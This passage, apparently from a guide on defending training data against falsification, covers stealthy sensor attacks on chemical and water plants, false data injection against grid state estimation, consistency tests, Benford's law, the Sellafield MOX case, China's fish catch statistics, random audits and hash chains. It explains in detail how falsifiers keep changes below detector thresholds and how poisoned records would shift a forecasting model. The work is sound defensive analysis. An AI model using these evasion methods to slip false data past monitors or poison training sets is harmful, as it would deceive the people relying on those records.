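Cárdenas and colleagues tested such attacks on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. The attacker falsified sensor readings to try to raise the reactor pressure from about 2,700 kilopascals to above the safety limit of 3,000, while avoiding an alarm for 20 hours. Some attacks made the largest possible change at once, some added a constant error, and others began slowly and accelerated towards the end.

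The CUSUM did not detect these attacks, but the plant stayed within safe limits. The accelerating attacks came closest to succeeding. Sudden attacks did little harm because the reactor responded slowly, and by the time it did, the attacker could add almost no further error without crossing the threshold. Cárdenas and colleagues caution that the plant's design is unusually resilient. A demand forecast has less of this protection because it starts to shift with the first false record.

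Detectors are usually judged by the share of attacks they find, which is no help against an attacker who always stays below the threshold, because that share is zero. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) instead measured how much damage an undetected attacker could do against different detectors with the same average time between false alarms.

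Urbina and colleagues ran one of their experiments on a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker reported that the water was rising more slowly than it was, so the tank would overflow before the controller closed the inlet. When the detector tested each reading separately, the attacker could spill water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. A CUSUM prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. They consider that rate tolerable, although it amounts to eight or nine a day.

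The CUSUM also limited hidden changes better than testing each reading separately, both in data from a large American water utility and, except at very low thresholds, in a simulated power grid. Yet most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had tested readings separately.

A better prediction of the true value further limits the attacker. In another part of the water plant, the attacker needed less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment when the detector used either of two simpler models of the process, and more than five when it used the most detailed one. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely. Urbina and colleagues also note that an attacker who controls every sensor and every valve can do anything to the plant while keeping the residuals at zero.

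### Gradual drift in simulated robots

*The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a preprint by Zhe Hong, examines how fast an error must grow for a detector to flag it. The experiments use four simulated robots that walk, run or hop. A neural network predicts each robot's next sensor readings, and the detectors monitor the squared difference between prediction and reading. Each run has 300 clean steps, which serve as a fixed baseline, followed by 700 steps in which a growing error affects the velocity readings.

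The detection rate rose steeply from about 0% to about 100% across tests in which the error grew progressively faster. The growth speed at which detection jumped varied roughly tenfold with the detector's settings, but the size of the neural network made almost no difference.

Business records probably have a similar sharp boundary, because any test with a fixed threshold and a limited period will miss changes that are slow enough. In the invented depot, a ramp of 0.05 units a week barely exceeds the allowance by the end of the year. A ramp of 0.14 just reaches the threshold in week 52, and one of 0.25 is almost certain to raise an alarm before then. The robots' critical speeds have no equivalent in a stock ledger.

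Hong also reports that a CUSUM had a false positive rate above 95% without any drift, and concludes that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to monitoring prediction errors because the errors vary over time in a way that violates the CUSUM's assumptions. The autocorrelation example shows that this difficulty is real, but Hong does not state the allowance or the threshold. If the figure counts runs with at least one false alarm, an ordinary setting could produce it. A CUSUM that raises one false alarm per 200 records on average would raise at least one in about 97% of clean 700-step runs, even with independent data. Hong's main detector is itself an exponentially weighted average, so the results are hardly evidence against accumulating tests in general.

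None of the tests detected an error that swings evenly above and below zero, whatever its strength. According to the preprint, the positive and negative deviations cancel out, but the tests monitor squared errors, which cannot cancel because they are never negative.

The comparison is also uneven because, at the same setting, the growing error ends up 700 times as large as the setting, while the swinging error never exceeds it. Size cannot fully explain the difference in detection, because the strongest swings were as large as some growing errors that the detectors found. The detectors may also have missed the swings because each cycle took 100 steps, so a swing changed the network's input and the reading it had to predict by almost the same amount. The near-zero detection rates for all four robots are also odd, because for one of them the detectors raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs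 with almost no drift.

A CUSUM for the mean can miss changes in opposite directions because it adds differences with their signs, so increases and decreases cancel. If the depot's falsifier widens a detector's limits by raising some weekly figures by 10 units and lowering an equal number by 10, in random order, the CUSUM raises an alarm only about once in 124 weeks.

Bourazas gives another CUSUM, for changes in variance. It measures each difference in standard deviations and squares it before adding it to the total. To detect a doubling of the variance, it subtracts 1.39 each week. The squares average 1 on the clean ledger, so the total tends to fall back to zero, but they average 2 on the falsified one, so the total rises by about 0.6 a week.

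## Which consistency tests expose records that look normal one at a time?

A consistency test checks whether different records agree in the ways they must if all of them are true, whereas the charts in the previous section compare one column of figures with its own past. When a mechanic at the invented depot draws four filters, the stock on the shelf falls by four, a work order names the vehicle, and a timesheet includes the time spent fitting them. A clerk who books four filters that nobody drew creates only the issue record. To make it look as well supported as a genuine one, he has to falsify the other records too.

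Each additional link that a test checks between records makes falsification harder, but how much harder depends on who keeps the linked record. A clerk who can edit work orders needs only another minute to add a false job. If the payroll office keeps the timesheets, he needs access to a second system or an accomplice there, and the extra hour has to appear in somebody's wages.

### The stock balance in the invented depot

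Every stock ledger must satisfy an accounting balance:

opening stock + receipts − issues = closing stock

Suppose the depot starts the year with 600 units of the part and receives 100 a week, which is what mechanics draw on average. The falsifier again adds 0.25 × *t* units to the recorded issues in week *t*. The numbers from 1 to *n* have an average of (*n* + 1)/2, so after *n* weeks the false units add up to

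0.25 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 0.25 × *n* × (*n* + 1)/2 = *n* × (*n* + 1)/8

After 12 weeks this is 12 × 13/8 = 19.5 units, and after 52 weeks it is 52 × 53/8 = 344.5 units.

| Weeks | Receipts | Recorded issues | Closing stock in the ledger | Units on the shelf | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,219.5 | 580.5 | 600 | 19.5 |
| 26 | 2,600 | 2,687.75 | 512.25 | 600 | 87.75 |
| 52 | 5,200 | 5,544.5 | 255.5 | 600 | 344.5 |

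The depot can find this gap only by counting the stock on the shelf. Stock software usually calculates the closing stock from the other three figures, so the equation balances no matter how many of the recorded issues are false.

A physical count detects the ramp much earlier than the CUSUM because busy and quiet weeks do not affect the gap between the ledger and the shelf. A genuine issue lowers both by the same amount. Apart from false entries, only counting errors and unrecorded movements affect the gap. If these have a standard deviation of 5 units, the gap is more than three times that by week 11, when the falsifier has booked 16.5 false units. By the time the CUSUM signals in week 35, the total is 157.5. A ramp of 0.05 units a week hardly moves the CUSUM in a year but leaves a gap of about 69 units after 52 weeks.

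Careless record-keeping can hide the gap for a while. If mechanics forget to record two of the units they take each week, the shelf should be 24 units short after 12 weeks. The 19.5 false issues would reduce the shortage to 4.5, and a manager might conclude that record-keeping had improved.

A falsifier who expects a count can close the gap in several ways, each of which creates a new disagreement.

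| How the falsifier closes the gap | Records that then disagree |
|---|---|
| Lowers the figure on the count sheet | Any later count by somebody else |
| Overstates the receipts | Delivery notes, supplier invoices and payments |
| Books an adjustment for "stock found" | Earlier counts, which found no such surplus |
| Removes the parts from the building | Work orders and the vehicles that should contain the parts |

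The last method is theft, and it leaves the stock balance correct. Whichever method he chooses, the ledger still shows about 5,544 units issued, but the workshop has jobs for only 5,200, so he must also invent jobs for the rest.

### Physical laws, timing and capacity

Sensor histories can also be checked for balance, because mass and energy are conserved. Water that enters a tank either leaves it or raises the level. In one of the water plant attacks described earlier, the attacker lowers the reported level by a millimetre every second. In a hypothetical tank with a base of two square metres, two litres a second would seem to disappear. After one minute, the volume calculated from the level sensor would be 120 litres lower than the volume calculated from the flow meters on the pipes.

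Flow meters have errors too, and a constant error accumulates just as the false issues do. If ten cubic metres flow into the tank every hour and the inlet meter reads 1% too high, the gap between the calculated level and the true one grows by five centimetres an hour. An operator therefore has to run the balance over a limited period or restart it from a measured level.

Conservation of energy sets a minimum for the energy use in some records. Lifting a cubic metre of water by ten metres takes at least 0.027 kilowatt-hours. If a log records 20 kilowatt-hours for lifting 1,000 cubic metres that far, at least one of the figures is wrong, since even a perfect pump would need 27.

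Another test checks whether the recorded order of events is possible. A mechanic cannot fit a part before the supplier delivers it, and a workshop cannot finish a repair before the vehicle arrives. Serial numbers can also reveal slips that were added late or deleted. If the depot's database numbers slips in the order it receives them, and a slip dated March has a number between two slips from June, somebody probably entered it in June. A missing number may point to a deleted slip. These irregularities can have innocent explanations, such as a clerk catching up on paper slips after a computer failure, and the serial number test fails if the falsifier can change the numbering.

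Capacity limits work best on small units of work. If a fitting takes 2.5 hours, a mechanic cannot do five in an eight-hour day. The whole workshop, with eight bays open 40 hours a week, can do 128 fittings a week. The average record under the slow ramp would not reach 128 units until week 112, so the workshop limit would do little to stop the falsifier in his first year.

### Relations between fields

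Some relations between records hold only approximately. Suppose each unit of the part needs one new gasket, but mechanics sometimes spoil a gasket or reuse an old one. The weekly difference between the number of parts issued and the number of gaskets issued might then have a standard deviation of 3 units. This is much smaller than the 10 units for the part alone, because a busy week raises both numbers.

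The depot can run the CUSUM from the previous section on this difference. If the settings stay the same when measured in standard deviations, the allowance falls from 2.5 units to 0.75 and the threshold from 80.1 units to about 24. The alarm now comes in week 17, after about 38 false units.

A falsifier who knows about the gaskets can book false gasket issues as well, but this opens a second gap, in the gasket stock.

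### Signs of invented numbers

Someone who invents whole records, instead of adding a little to genuine ones, has to imitate random variation, and invented figures often vary too little. If a clerk makes up 13 weekly totals with a standard deviation of 5, when genuine totals have a standard deviation of 10, the genuine totals would show that little variation in fewer than one in 200 quarters. A chart with only outer limits would miss this, because the invented figures lie closer to the mean than real ones.

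Repeated values are another sign. Two genuine weekly totals are equal about 2.8% of the time, so comparing one year with the next, week by week, should produce one or two matches. The chance that four given weeks all match their counterparts is about one in 1.6 million.

The last digits of genuine weekly totals should be spread almost evenly from 0 to 9, while people who invent numbers may favour some digits. But a year has only 52 totals, about five per digit, so only a strong preference would be visible. The slow ramp shows none of these signs because every record keeps its genuine variation.

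### When does Benford's law apply?

Auditors often look at first digits instead, using Benford's law. In data that follow the law, the share of values whose first digit is *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10. The distance from 10 to 20 is the same share of the distance from 10 to 100, as is 100 to 200 of 100 to 1,000. So if values are spread smoothly over several powers of ten on this scale, about 30.1% of them will begin with 1.

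The values of all purchase orders at the invented depot might follow Benford's law, since they range from pennies for a washer to thousands for an engine, but the weekly issues of one part do not. Those weekly totals have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about half of the genuine ones begin with 1, a third begin with 9 and practically none begin with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. An auditor who applied the law to them would reject a genuine ledger. The law is also unsuitable for part numbers, which people assign, and for readings that stay in a narrow range, such as room temperatures.

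Even in suitable data, the first-digit test is not very sensitive. Among 1,000 order values, the share that begin with 1 typically varies by chance by about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error). A falsifier who invents values with all nine first digits equally common can replace about 150 of the 1,000 before that share falls by two standard errors. He could also raise every value by 13% without disturbing the pattern, because multiplying all values by one factor only shifts them along the logarithmic scale.

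An honest organisation's records can also deviate from Benford's law. If orders above £500 need a manager's signature, buyers may split large orders to stay under the limit, so many values will begin with 4.

### Copied measurements at Sellafield

In 1999, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) discovered falsified measurements of fuel pellets at its Sellafield plant. *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, an April 2000 briefing from the UK Parliament's science office (POST), describes the case and the findings of the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. An automatic laser gauge measured the diameter of every pellet. As an extra check for the customer, workers then measured about 5% of the accepted pellets again by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet.

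The inspectorate confirmed that workers had copied some of these hand measurements from earlier spreadsheets. Four of the plant's five shifts were involved to varying extents. According to *The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry*, the workers also changed the lot and batch numbers so that each copy looked genuine.

Each copied figure was a real measurement of another pellet and lay within the limits. A whole copied block also had the digits and variation of real measurements, so most tests on a single sheet would have found nothing wrong. On 20 August 1999, a member of the quality control team noticed similarities between the data for successive lots. This person worked for an employment agency, not BNFL, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. Two weeks later, a process worker admitted the falsification. BNFL first estimated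 that it affected 11 lots, but The Independent reported that an internal investigation had raised the number to 22.

The earliest case the inspectorate acknowledged dates from 1996. According to an answer in Hansard (2000), somebody accidentally deleted the measurements for a lot that had already passed, and data from an earlier lot replaced them. Green Action, a campaign group that opposed the use of the fuel in Japan, claims in its *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) that falsification began in 1994 or 1995. Either way, at least three years passed between the first known copy and the discovery. The evidence does not establish that the copying was continuous.

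A formal statistical test did worse than the observant inspector at finding data copied to a different position. Green Action quotes the regulator's admission that its own analysis missed a falsified lot called P814. Somebody had copied a large section of one spreadsheet to a different place in another, which the test was not designed to detect.

A better search would compare every position with every other. The regulator examined 392 lots, which form 76,636 pairs, and edie, an environmental news service, reports about 600 measurements per sheet. A search for 20 matching values in a row would therefore make about 28 billion comparisons. If two genuine measurements agreed one time in five, a rate chosen purely for illustration, about three such searches in 10,000 would produce at least one match by chance. If neighbouring pellets resemble each other, chance matches are more common and the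 search should require longer runs.

Kansai Electric, the Japanese customer, used a different test, comparing the diameters of the hand-measured pellets with those of the whole lot. The hand-measured pellets were supposed to be a random sample, so the two distributions should have been roughly the same. In 16 lots the difference was especially large. Some sample distributions had a different shape altogether, some were wider than the full lot's, and some had peaks that the full lot's lacked. Kansai also reported that when a pellet was outside the limits, workers turned it by 90 degrees to find an acceptable reading. A search for duplicates would miss this because every reading is new.

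The mismatch alone does not prove falsification. According to Green Action, the automatic gauge took all three readings within about two millimetres of a pellet's centre, so it may have missed differences in diameter towards the ends.

The regulator could not establish a motive. In conclusions quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, it named tedious work, poor workplace design and the ease of manipulating the data system as contributing factors. Nothing suggests that the workers wanted to influence a model, but a model trained on the copied sheets would have underestimated the variation between lots.

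### False readings that fit the equations

Every consistency test can miss false records that agree with each other. Researchers studying electricity grids have analyzed this problem most precisely.

Grid operators cannot measure everything without error, so they use state estimation, which combines meter readings with the equations of power flow to estimate quantities such as the voltage angle at each junction. There are more readings than unknowns, so the readings should agree apart from small meter errors. The operator suspects a bad reading if the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the values calculated from the estimates, are too large.

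Suppose two power lines, called feeders, leave a substation. Each has a meter, and a third meter measures their total. Each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt (MW). The two feeder readings should add up to the total, but meter errors usually leave a small gap. The best estimate of the true flows adjusts each reading by a third of the gap, so the squares of these adjustments, called residuals, add up to a third of the squared gap. With an alarm threshold of 6.63 for this sum, 1% of genuine sets of readings trigger a false alarm.

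| Readings in MW | Feeder A | Feeder B | Total | A + B − total | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 60.4 | 39.8 | 100.5 | −0.3 | 0.03 |
| A raised by 6 | 66.4 | 39.8 | 100.5 | 5.7 | 10.83 |
| A and the total raised by 6 | 66.4 | 39.8 | 106.5 | −0.3 | 0.03 |

Changing one meter's reading sets off the alarm, but changing two readings consistently leaves the residuals unchanged, even though the estimate for feeder A is then 6 MW too high.

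Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this holds for whole grids. In the simplified linear model that they used, the readings *z* depend on the unknown state *x* through

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where the matrix *H* contains the grid's equations and *e* the meter errors. The operator calculates an estimate *x̂* and checks the size of the residual *z* − *Hx̂*. Now suppose that the false amounts added to the readings equal *Hc*, the effect that some change of state *c* would really have had. The estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

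(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is the old residual, so no threshold can separate the false readings from the genuine ones.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), the longer journal version, simulated such attacks on standard test grids. The largest had 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker needed to control only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one state variable. The paper also showed that an attacker can go further by using the small errors the test tolerates. In the invented substation, an attacker who raised feeder A by 6 MW and the total by only 5 MW would leave a gap of 0.7 MW, which is still quite ordinary.

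These attacks are difficult in practice. The attacker needs to know the grid's current configuration, which normally only the control centre has and which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures. The attacker also has to tamper with meters in protected places or intercept their readings. In large grids the linear model becomes inaccurate, so an attack designed with it may have a limited effect. An experienced operator may also notice that something is wrong.

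A clerk in the invented depot faces none of these difficulties with the stock balance, because he knows the equation and it never changes. If he books 19.5 false issues and lowers the count sheet by 19.5, the ledger matches the count.

### Protecting selected measurements

The usual defense is to secure some of the measurements so that an attacker cannot alter them, but it matters which ones. If the operator of the hypothetical substation protects only the meter for the total, an attacker can raise the reading for feeder A by 6 MW and lower the reading for feeder B by the same amount without changing their sum. If the operator also protects the meter on feeder B, a false reading on A will not match the difference between the total and B.

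In a larger grid, the protected meters have to determine the entire state by themselves. Any false change of state would then have to alter at least one protected reading, which the attacker cannot do. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns. In the linear model of the 300-junction grid, the unknowns are the voltage angles at 299 junctions relative to a reference junction, so the operator would have to protect at least 299 of the 1,122 meters. Protecting fewer still forces the attacker to find a combination of unprotected meters to falsify. The protection also has to cover each reading's whole path to the control centre, since an attacker can change a correct reading on the way.

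Even with full protection, meter errors can hide small falsifications. In the hypothetical substation, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.7 MW, so the test would miss a false 3 MW on feeder A about four times in five. If the falsification continued, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the gaps would accumulate the error.

In the depot, the corresponding measure is a count by somebody who cannot book issues or edit the count sheet afterwards. This protects the closing stock, but the depot also needs receipt figures that the clerk cannot alter, for example from the supplier's invoices. If the opening stock, receipts and closing stock are protected, the clerk cannot falsify the total number of units that left the shelf. He could still move false issues from one week to another between counts, or take the parts himself.

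### Physics-based and learned relations

Attackers can also use a neural network to generate false readings that resemble normal ones. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that such readings can fit the grid's equations too well. The network suppresses the random noise present in real meter readings, so the residuals become unusually small.

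The usual test misses this because it raises an alarm only when the residuals are large. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit on the residuals, which needs no examples of attacks. In simulations of grids with 14 and 118 junctions that used the full nonlinear equations, the two-limit test detected up to 99% of the attacks from three representative methods. The usual test detected at most 5% at a similar false alarm rate.

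A lower limit on the sum of squared residuals can be effective at detecting generated readings with too little noise. For example, a grid might have 100 more readings than unknowns. If each residual is measured in units of the meter error, the squares for genuine readings add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If generated readings contain only half the normal noise, the sum is about 25, more than five standard deviations below the expected value.

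The method depends on a flaw that attackers may be able to correct. An attacker who adds a consistent change to genuine readings, as in the 2009 attack, preserves their natural noise and stays within both limits. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) tests a more deliberate version, which distorts the estimated voltages in one part of the grid as much as possible while satisfying the power balance and operating limits and keeping the residuals close to their normal pattern. A test for unusually small residuals should find little evidence of this attack.

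That work uses a physics-informed neural network, which is trained on data and penalised for violating physical equations. The network is meant to keep its estimate close to the true state even when the readings are consistent with a false one. Because the false state fits the current readings just as well, the network also needs other information, such as which states usually occurred in the past.

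Relations learned from past data are useful where no exact law exists, but a falsifier can shift them by corrupting the data they are learned from. In the invented depot, the ratio of parts to gaskets is 1 on clean records. If the depot estimates it from the last 13 weeks of the slow ramp, it gets about 1.115. A later record of 113 parts and 100 gaskets then differs from the expected parts count by only 1.5 instead of 13. Retraining cannot shift the stock balance, because its equation contains no learned numbers.

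## What do independent sources and preserved copies reveal?

A falsifier who can edit every linked record can make them all agree. Redundancy is a defence against this. It means recording, storing or estimating the same fact more than once, by means that do not share a weakness. A second source, such as another sensor or a customer's own tally, helps to show whether a record was true when entered. A preserved copy shows whether anyone has changed the record since.

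### Two records of the same issues

Suppose the workshops that receive parts from the invented depot count them on arrival and keep the weekly totals in their own system. If *x* units really change hands in a week and the clerk books *f* false ones,

ledger = *x* + *f* + ledger error

workshop total = *x* + workshop error

difference = *f* + ledger error − workshop error

The real demand *x* cancels out, along with its standard deviation of 10 units. Only small errors remain, such as miscounts or parts that leave the depot on a Friday and arrive on a Monday. If these errors give the difference a standard deviation of 2 units, the slow ramp reaches three standard deviations in week 24, when the clerk is adding 6 units a week. In the ledger alone, three standard deviations are 30 units, which the ramp would take 120 weeks to reach.

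The table compares the tests on the average path of the ramp, with the same CUSUM settings as before, measured in standard deviations.

| Test | Week of the alarm | False units booked by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger alone, each week separately | 120 | 1,815 |
| Ledger alone, CUSUM | 35 | 157.5 |
| Difference, each week separately | 24 | 75 |
| Difference, CUSUM | 13 | 22.75 |

Random variation often makes the alarm go off earlier. When the depot tests each week's difference separately, the chance of an alarm by week 16 is slightly above 50%.

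A second source also helps avoid false alarms from concept drift. If the depot's fleet grows, the ledger and the workshop totals rise together and the difference between them stays near zero, so the growth does not cause an alarm. Control charts on the ledger alone cannot make this comparison, and neither can paired detectors, because both detectors read the same records.

The difference still needs its own baseline. The workshops' total might be one unit lower on average because they regularly reject a part that arrives damaged. The depot should estimate this offset once, from a period it trusts, and keep it fixed, because a rolling offset would come to include the clerk's false units, as the rolling baseline did.

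In a plant, the second source can be an instrument that works on a different principle, such as a pressure gauge in a tank that also has a float. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in the US and six other countries, suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors. Its examples include vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the operators' own senses. The advice concerns outputs, but staff could also use the same readings to check the historical records used to train a model.

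### Voting among three sources

When two records disagree, the difference does not show which one is wrong, or whether both are. A third source can settle this. Suppose the invented depot puts a scale under the bin and calculates issues from the weight. In week 52 the ledger shows 113 units, the workshops 101 and the scale 99. The workshop and scale figures nearly agree, so the depot has good reason to suspect the ledger.

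The depot could also train its forecasting model on the median of the three figures, which here is 101. The mean would be 104.3, and the clerk could push it as high as he liked by entering a larger number. The median stays between the two genuine figures, however extreme the false one is. If each genuine record has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 units, the clerk can raise the median by at most 0.8 units a week on average, compared with 13 units in the ledger.

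A majority vote fails when most of the sources are false. The depot needs three sources to outvote one false source, and five to outvote two. NSA's guidance recommends a similar approach for data collected from the web, where a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. The guidance also suggests combining the predictions of several models. A depot will rarely have five ways to count filters, so it may have to use two sources and investigate when they disagree.

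### When two sources are really one

Suppose each of three records has a 2% chance of being false in a given year. If different people keep them and the risks are unrelated, the chance that at least two are false is about 0.12%. If the risk is instead that one administrator with access to all three will falsify them together, the chance is 2%, and the extra copies add almost no protection.

Shared weaknesses are easy to overlook because they often lie upstream of the records. Two databases may take their figures from the same scanner. Two sensors may send their readings through one network device, run the same supplier's software or depend on one technician for calibration. Staff in different offices may report to the same manager, who wants a particular result.

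Independence can also disappear over time. Suppose the workshops get busy, count only one delivery in five, and copy the quantity for the rest from the depot's slip. Only a fifth of the false units then appear in the difference. Because the copied entries match exactly, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 2 units to about 0.9, and the two systems seem to agree more closely than before. A depot that notices such an improvement should investigate the cause.

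### Random audits

If a second source for every record would cost too much, an organisation can check a random sample. In the invented depot, an auditor could draw slips at random, find the vehicle named on each one and see whether it has the parts.

If a share *p* of the slips is false, a sample of *n* slips misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs

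*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

Suppose the clerk records the year's false units on 57 slips of six units each, alongside 1,300 genuine slips. About 4.2% of the slips are then false, so a random sample of 70 is enough for the auditor. If the clerk instead adds one unit to each of about 344 genuine slips, each false record looks more plausible, but 26% of the slips are wrong and the auditor needs to sample only 10. Spreading the false units over more slips makes them harder to detect with control charts but easier to detect with a random audit.

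This assumes that the auditor recognises every false slip. An extra filter on a real job is harder to disprove than a job that never took place. If the auditor recognises only half the false slips, the required samples double to about 140 and 22.

Audits are less likely to find false slips early in the ramp. In the first quarter, the clerk books about 23 false units, on four slips of about six units each, among 325 genuine slips. An auditor would have to check 173 of the 329 slips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false slip.

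A wrong slip can also be an honest mistake. If 1% of genuine slips contain an error, a sample of 70 has about an even chance of including at least one. Several errors that all raise the recorded figure are better evidence of falsification than a single discrepancy.

The clerk must not be able to predict which slips the auditor will choose, or to alter the results afterwards. At Sellafield, the copied figures were supposed to come from checking a sample of pellets. An auditor who samples only from the ledger will never find a deleted slip, so the auditor should draw part of the sample from work orders and trace those to the ledger.

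### China's reported fish catch

In the 1990s, fisheries scientists began to suspect that China was reporting more fish than its boats caught. The case shows how researchers can test a long official record against an outside estimate, although it involved misreporting rather than an attack on an AI model. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the world's catch statistics and relies on governments for the figures.

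*The Marine Fisheries of China* (Watson, Pang and Pauly, 2001) estimated how much fish the sea off China should yield. A program divided the oceans into cells half a degree wide and assigned each reported catch to cells within the reported statistical area where the species lives and the country's boats may fish. On average, 53% of China's landings were in broad categories such as "miscellaneous marine fishes", so the researchers used the catches of Taiwan and South Korea to fill in likely species. The program placed about 95% of the world's landings in cells.

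The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts landings per square kilometre from water depth and primary productivity, the rate at which plankton and plants produce organic matter. Along the Chinese coast, the reported figures implied at least 10 tonnes per square kilometre a year in many cells, but the model predicted 2 to 5 tonnes for most of that area. China reported 19% of the world's landings, although its waters contained only 1.4% of the world's continental shelf.

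At the predicted rates, China's landings in the two statistical areas studied would have averaged 2.7 million tonnes a year in the 1990s. This is 64% less than reported, so the reported figure must have been about 7.5 million tonnes a year.

The prediction depended partly on the record it tested. The researchers trained the model on landings worldwide, including China's, and scaled its output to the reported world total. If China's figures were too high, both steps would tend to raise the prediction for China, so they do not explain the gap. But many countries report too little, which makes the world total too low. Watson and colleagues therefore say that the model can show that the rates off China were abnormally high, but cannot give an accurate figure for any one country.

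They also considered whether China had counted fish from distant waters as coastal catch, but concluded that its distant fleet caught too little to account for the difference. That argument looks weaker now. China did not tell FAO which statistical areas its fish came from, so FAO staff assigned whatever they could not place elsewhere to the area off China's coast. UBC News' *Nations negotiate fishing in Arctic high seas* (2016) mentions a later estimate by Pauly and colleagues that the distant fleet may have caught as much as 4.6 million tonnes a year between 2000 and 2011, while China reported 368,000. If similar unreported catches in the 1990s entered the domestic figures, some of the apparent excess may have been real fish from other seas, but the later estimate does not cover those years.

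Local officials had a plausible motive to exaggerate. A Chinese fisheries official denied this in December 2001, saying that fishing was too small a part of the economy to matter. But Associated Press (2001) reported that a spokesman for the same ministry had described a policy, in effect until two years earlier, that based promotions on increases in the catch. In 1998 the central government introduced a zero-growth policy, and the reported catch promptly stopped rising. *Comments on FAO's State of Fisheries and Aquaculture, or 'SOFIA 2010'* (Pauly and Froese, 2011) interprets this as a sign that officials adjusted the statistics to match the policy.

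FAO had already spent more than six years trying to resolve the over-reporting without obtaining a correction. It described "strong denial and political opposition" from China's Ministry of Agriculture. But Richard Grainger, who ran FAO's fisheries data unit, said in Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* that the "alleged discrepancies" mattered mainly for China's coastal fisheries, because the country was not an important exporter of food fish.

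The figures also distorted the world total. According to FAO's summary, an expanded analysis in *Nature* at the end of 2001 concluded that the world's marine catch had probably been falling since 1988, although the official total stayed fairly level. A forecasting model trained on that total would have learned the wrong trend because of one large contributor's records.

China later lowered its figures by 13.5%. Pauly and Froese consider this insufficient and want China to set up a proper sample survey of its ports and landing places, much like the random audits in the depot. Pauly also co-wrote the original study, so his view is not independent. The size of the error is still uncertain. The 2001 report implies an excess of about 4.8 million tonnes in an average year of the 1990s, while Scientific American's *China Estimated to Dramatically Underreport Its Overseas Fishing Catch* (2013) says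 that Pauly's team found at least 6 million.

Reported catches can also rise because a country counts better. Indonesia's reported catch grew from under 4 million tonnes in the early 2000s to over 6.7 million in 2018, and FAO's *Capture fisheries production* attributes part of the increase to changes in how Indonesia collects and processes data.

An estimate as rough as the fisheries model's could reveal a figure nearly three times too high, but it would not expose the clerk in the invented depot, whose ledger is 13% too high at the end of the year.

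### Hashes and hash chains

Independent sources often do not go back as far as the records used to train a model. For older records, an organisation can instead preserve evidence of what they contained on a known date.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single digit gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 32-byte codes.

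A hash chain links records by including the previous code in the calculation of the next. A toy version for the invented depot could use this rule:

new code = remainder after dividing (37 × previous code + recorded issues) by 997

The next table starts from a code of 1 and shows what happens if somebody later changes the issues in week 2 from 114 to 120.

| Week | Original issues | Original code | Altered issues | New code |
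|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 135 | 98 | 135 |
| 2 | 114 | 124 | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | 86 | 686 | 86 | 908 |
| 4 | 102 | 559 | 102 | 797 |

The edit changes every code from week 2 onwards, so the week 4 code is enough to reveal it. With this simple rule, a falsifier could also alter later weeks so that the last code is 559 again. A cryptographic hash prevents that, but a falsifier who can write to the file of codes could still recalculate all the later ones. The depot therefore has to keep the latest code where he cannot change it, for example with an outside auditor. That code can then be used to detect changes to any earlier record.

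A digital signature links a hash to a key holder. The signer uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. In its guidance, the NSA tells organisations to sign the original data and to have each person sign the changes they make. This helps investigators find out whose key was used to sign a false record, although an insider may have borrowed a colleague's key.

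The guidance also recommends an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. To correct a recorded quantity from six units to four, the clerk adds a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain visible. NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. If the log keeps the hash of a deleted record, the rest of the chain can still be verified, but nobody can check what the deleted record contained.

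The codes take up little space. If the invented depot writes 500,000 slips a year, a SHA-256 code for each takes up 16 megabytes. The water treatment plant described earlier records 51 signals every second, so a code for each reading would take up about 51 gigabytes a year. One code an hour for all the signals would take up less than 300 kilobytes a year, but a mismatch would then show only that something in that hour's 183,600 readings had changed.

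A tree of hashes can locate the change more precisely. The depot hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. If the final hashes of two copies differ, an investigator can follow the mismatch down the tree to the altered record. For a million records, the search takes about 20 steps.

Most of the work is probably in protecting keys, replacing software that overwrites old values and investigating mismatches. NSA's guidance does not estimate how much work these tasks require.

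### Comparing trusted snapshots

A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but not what it contained before. A trusted snapshot shows both because it preserves the records as they stood on a known date, and later edits cannot change it.

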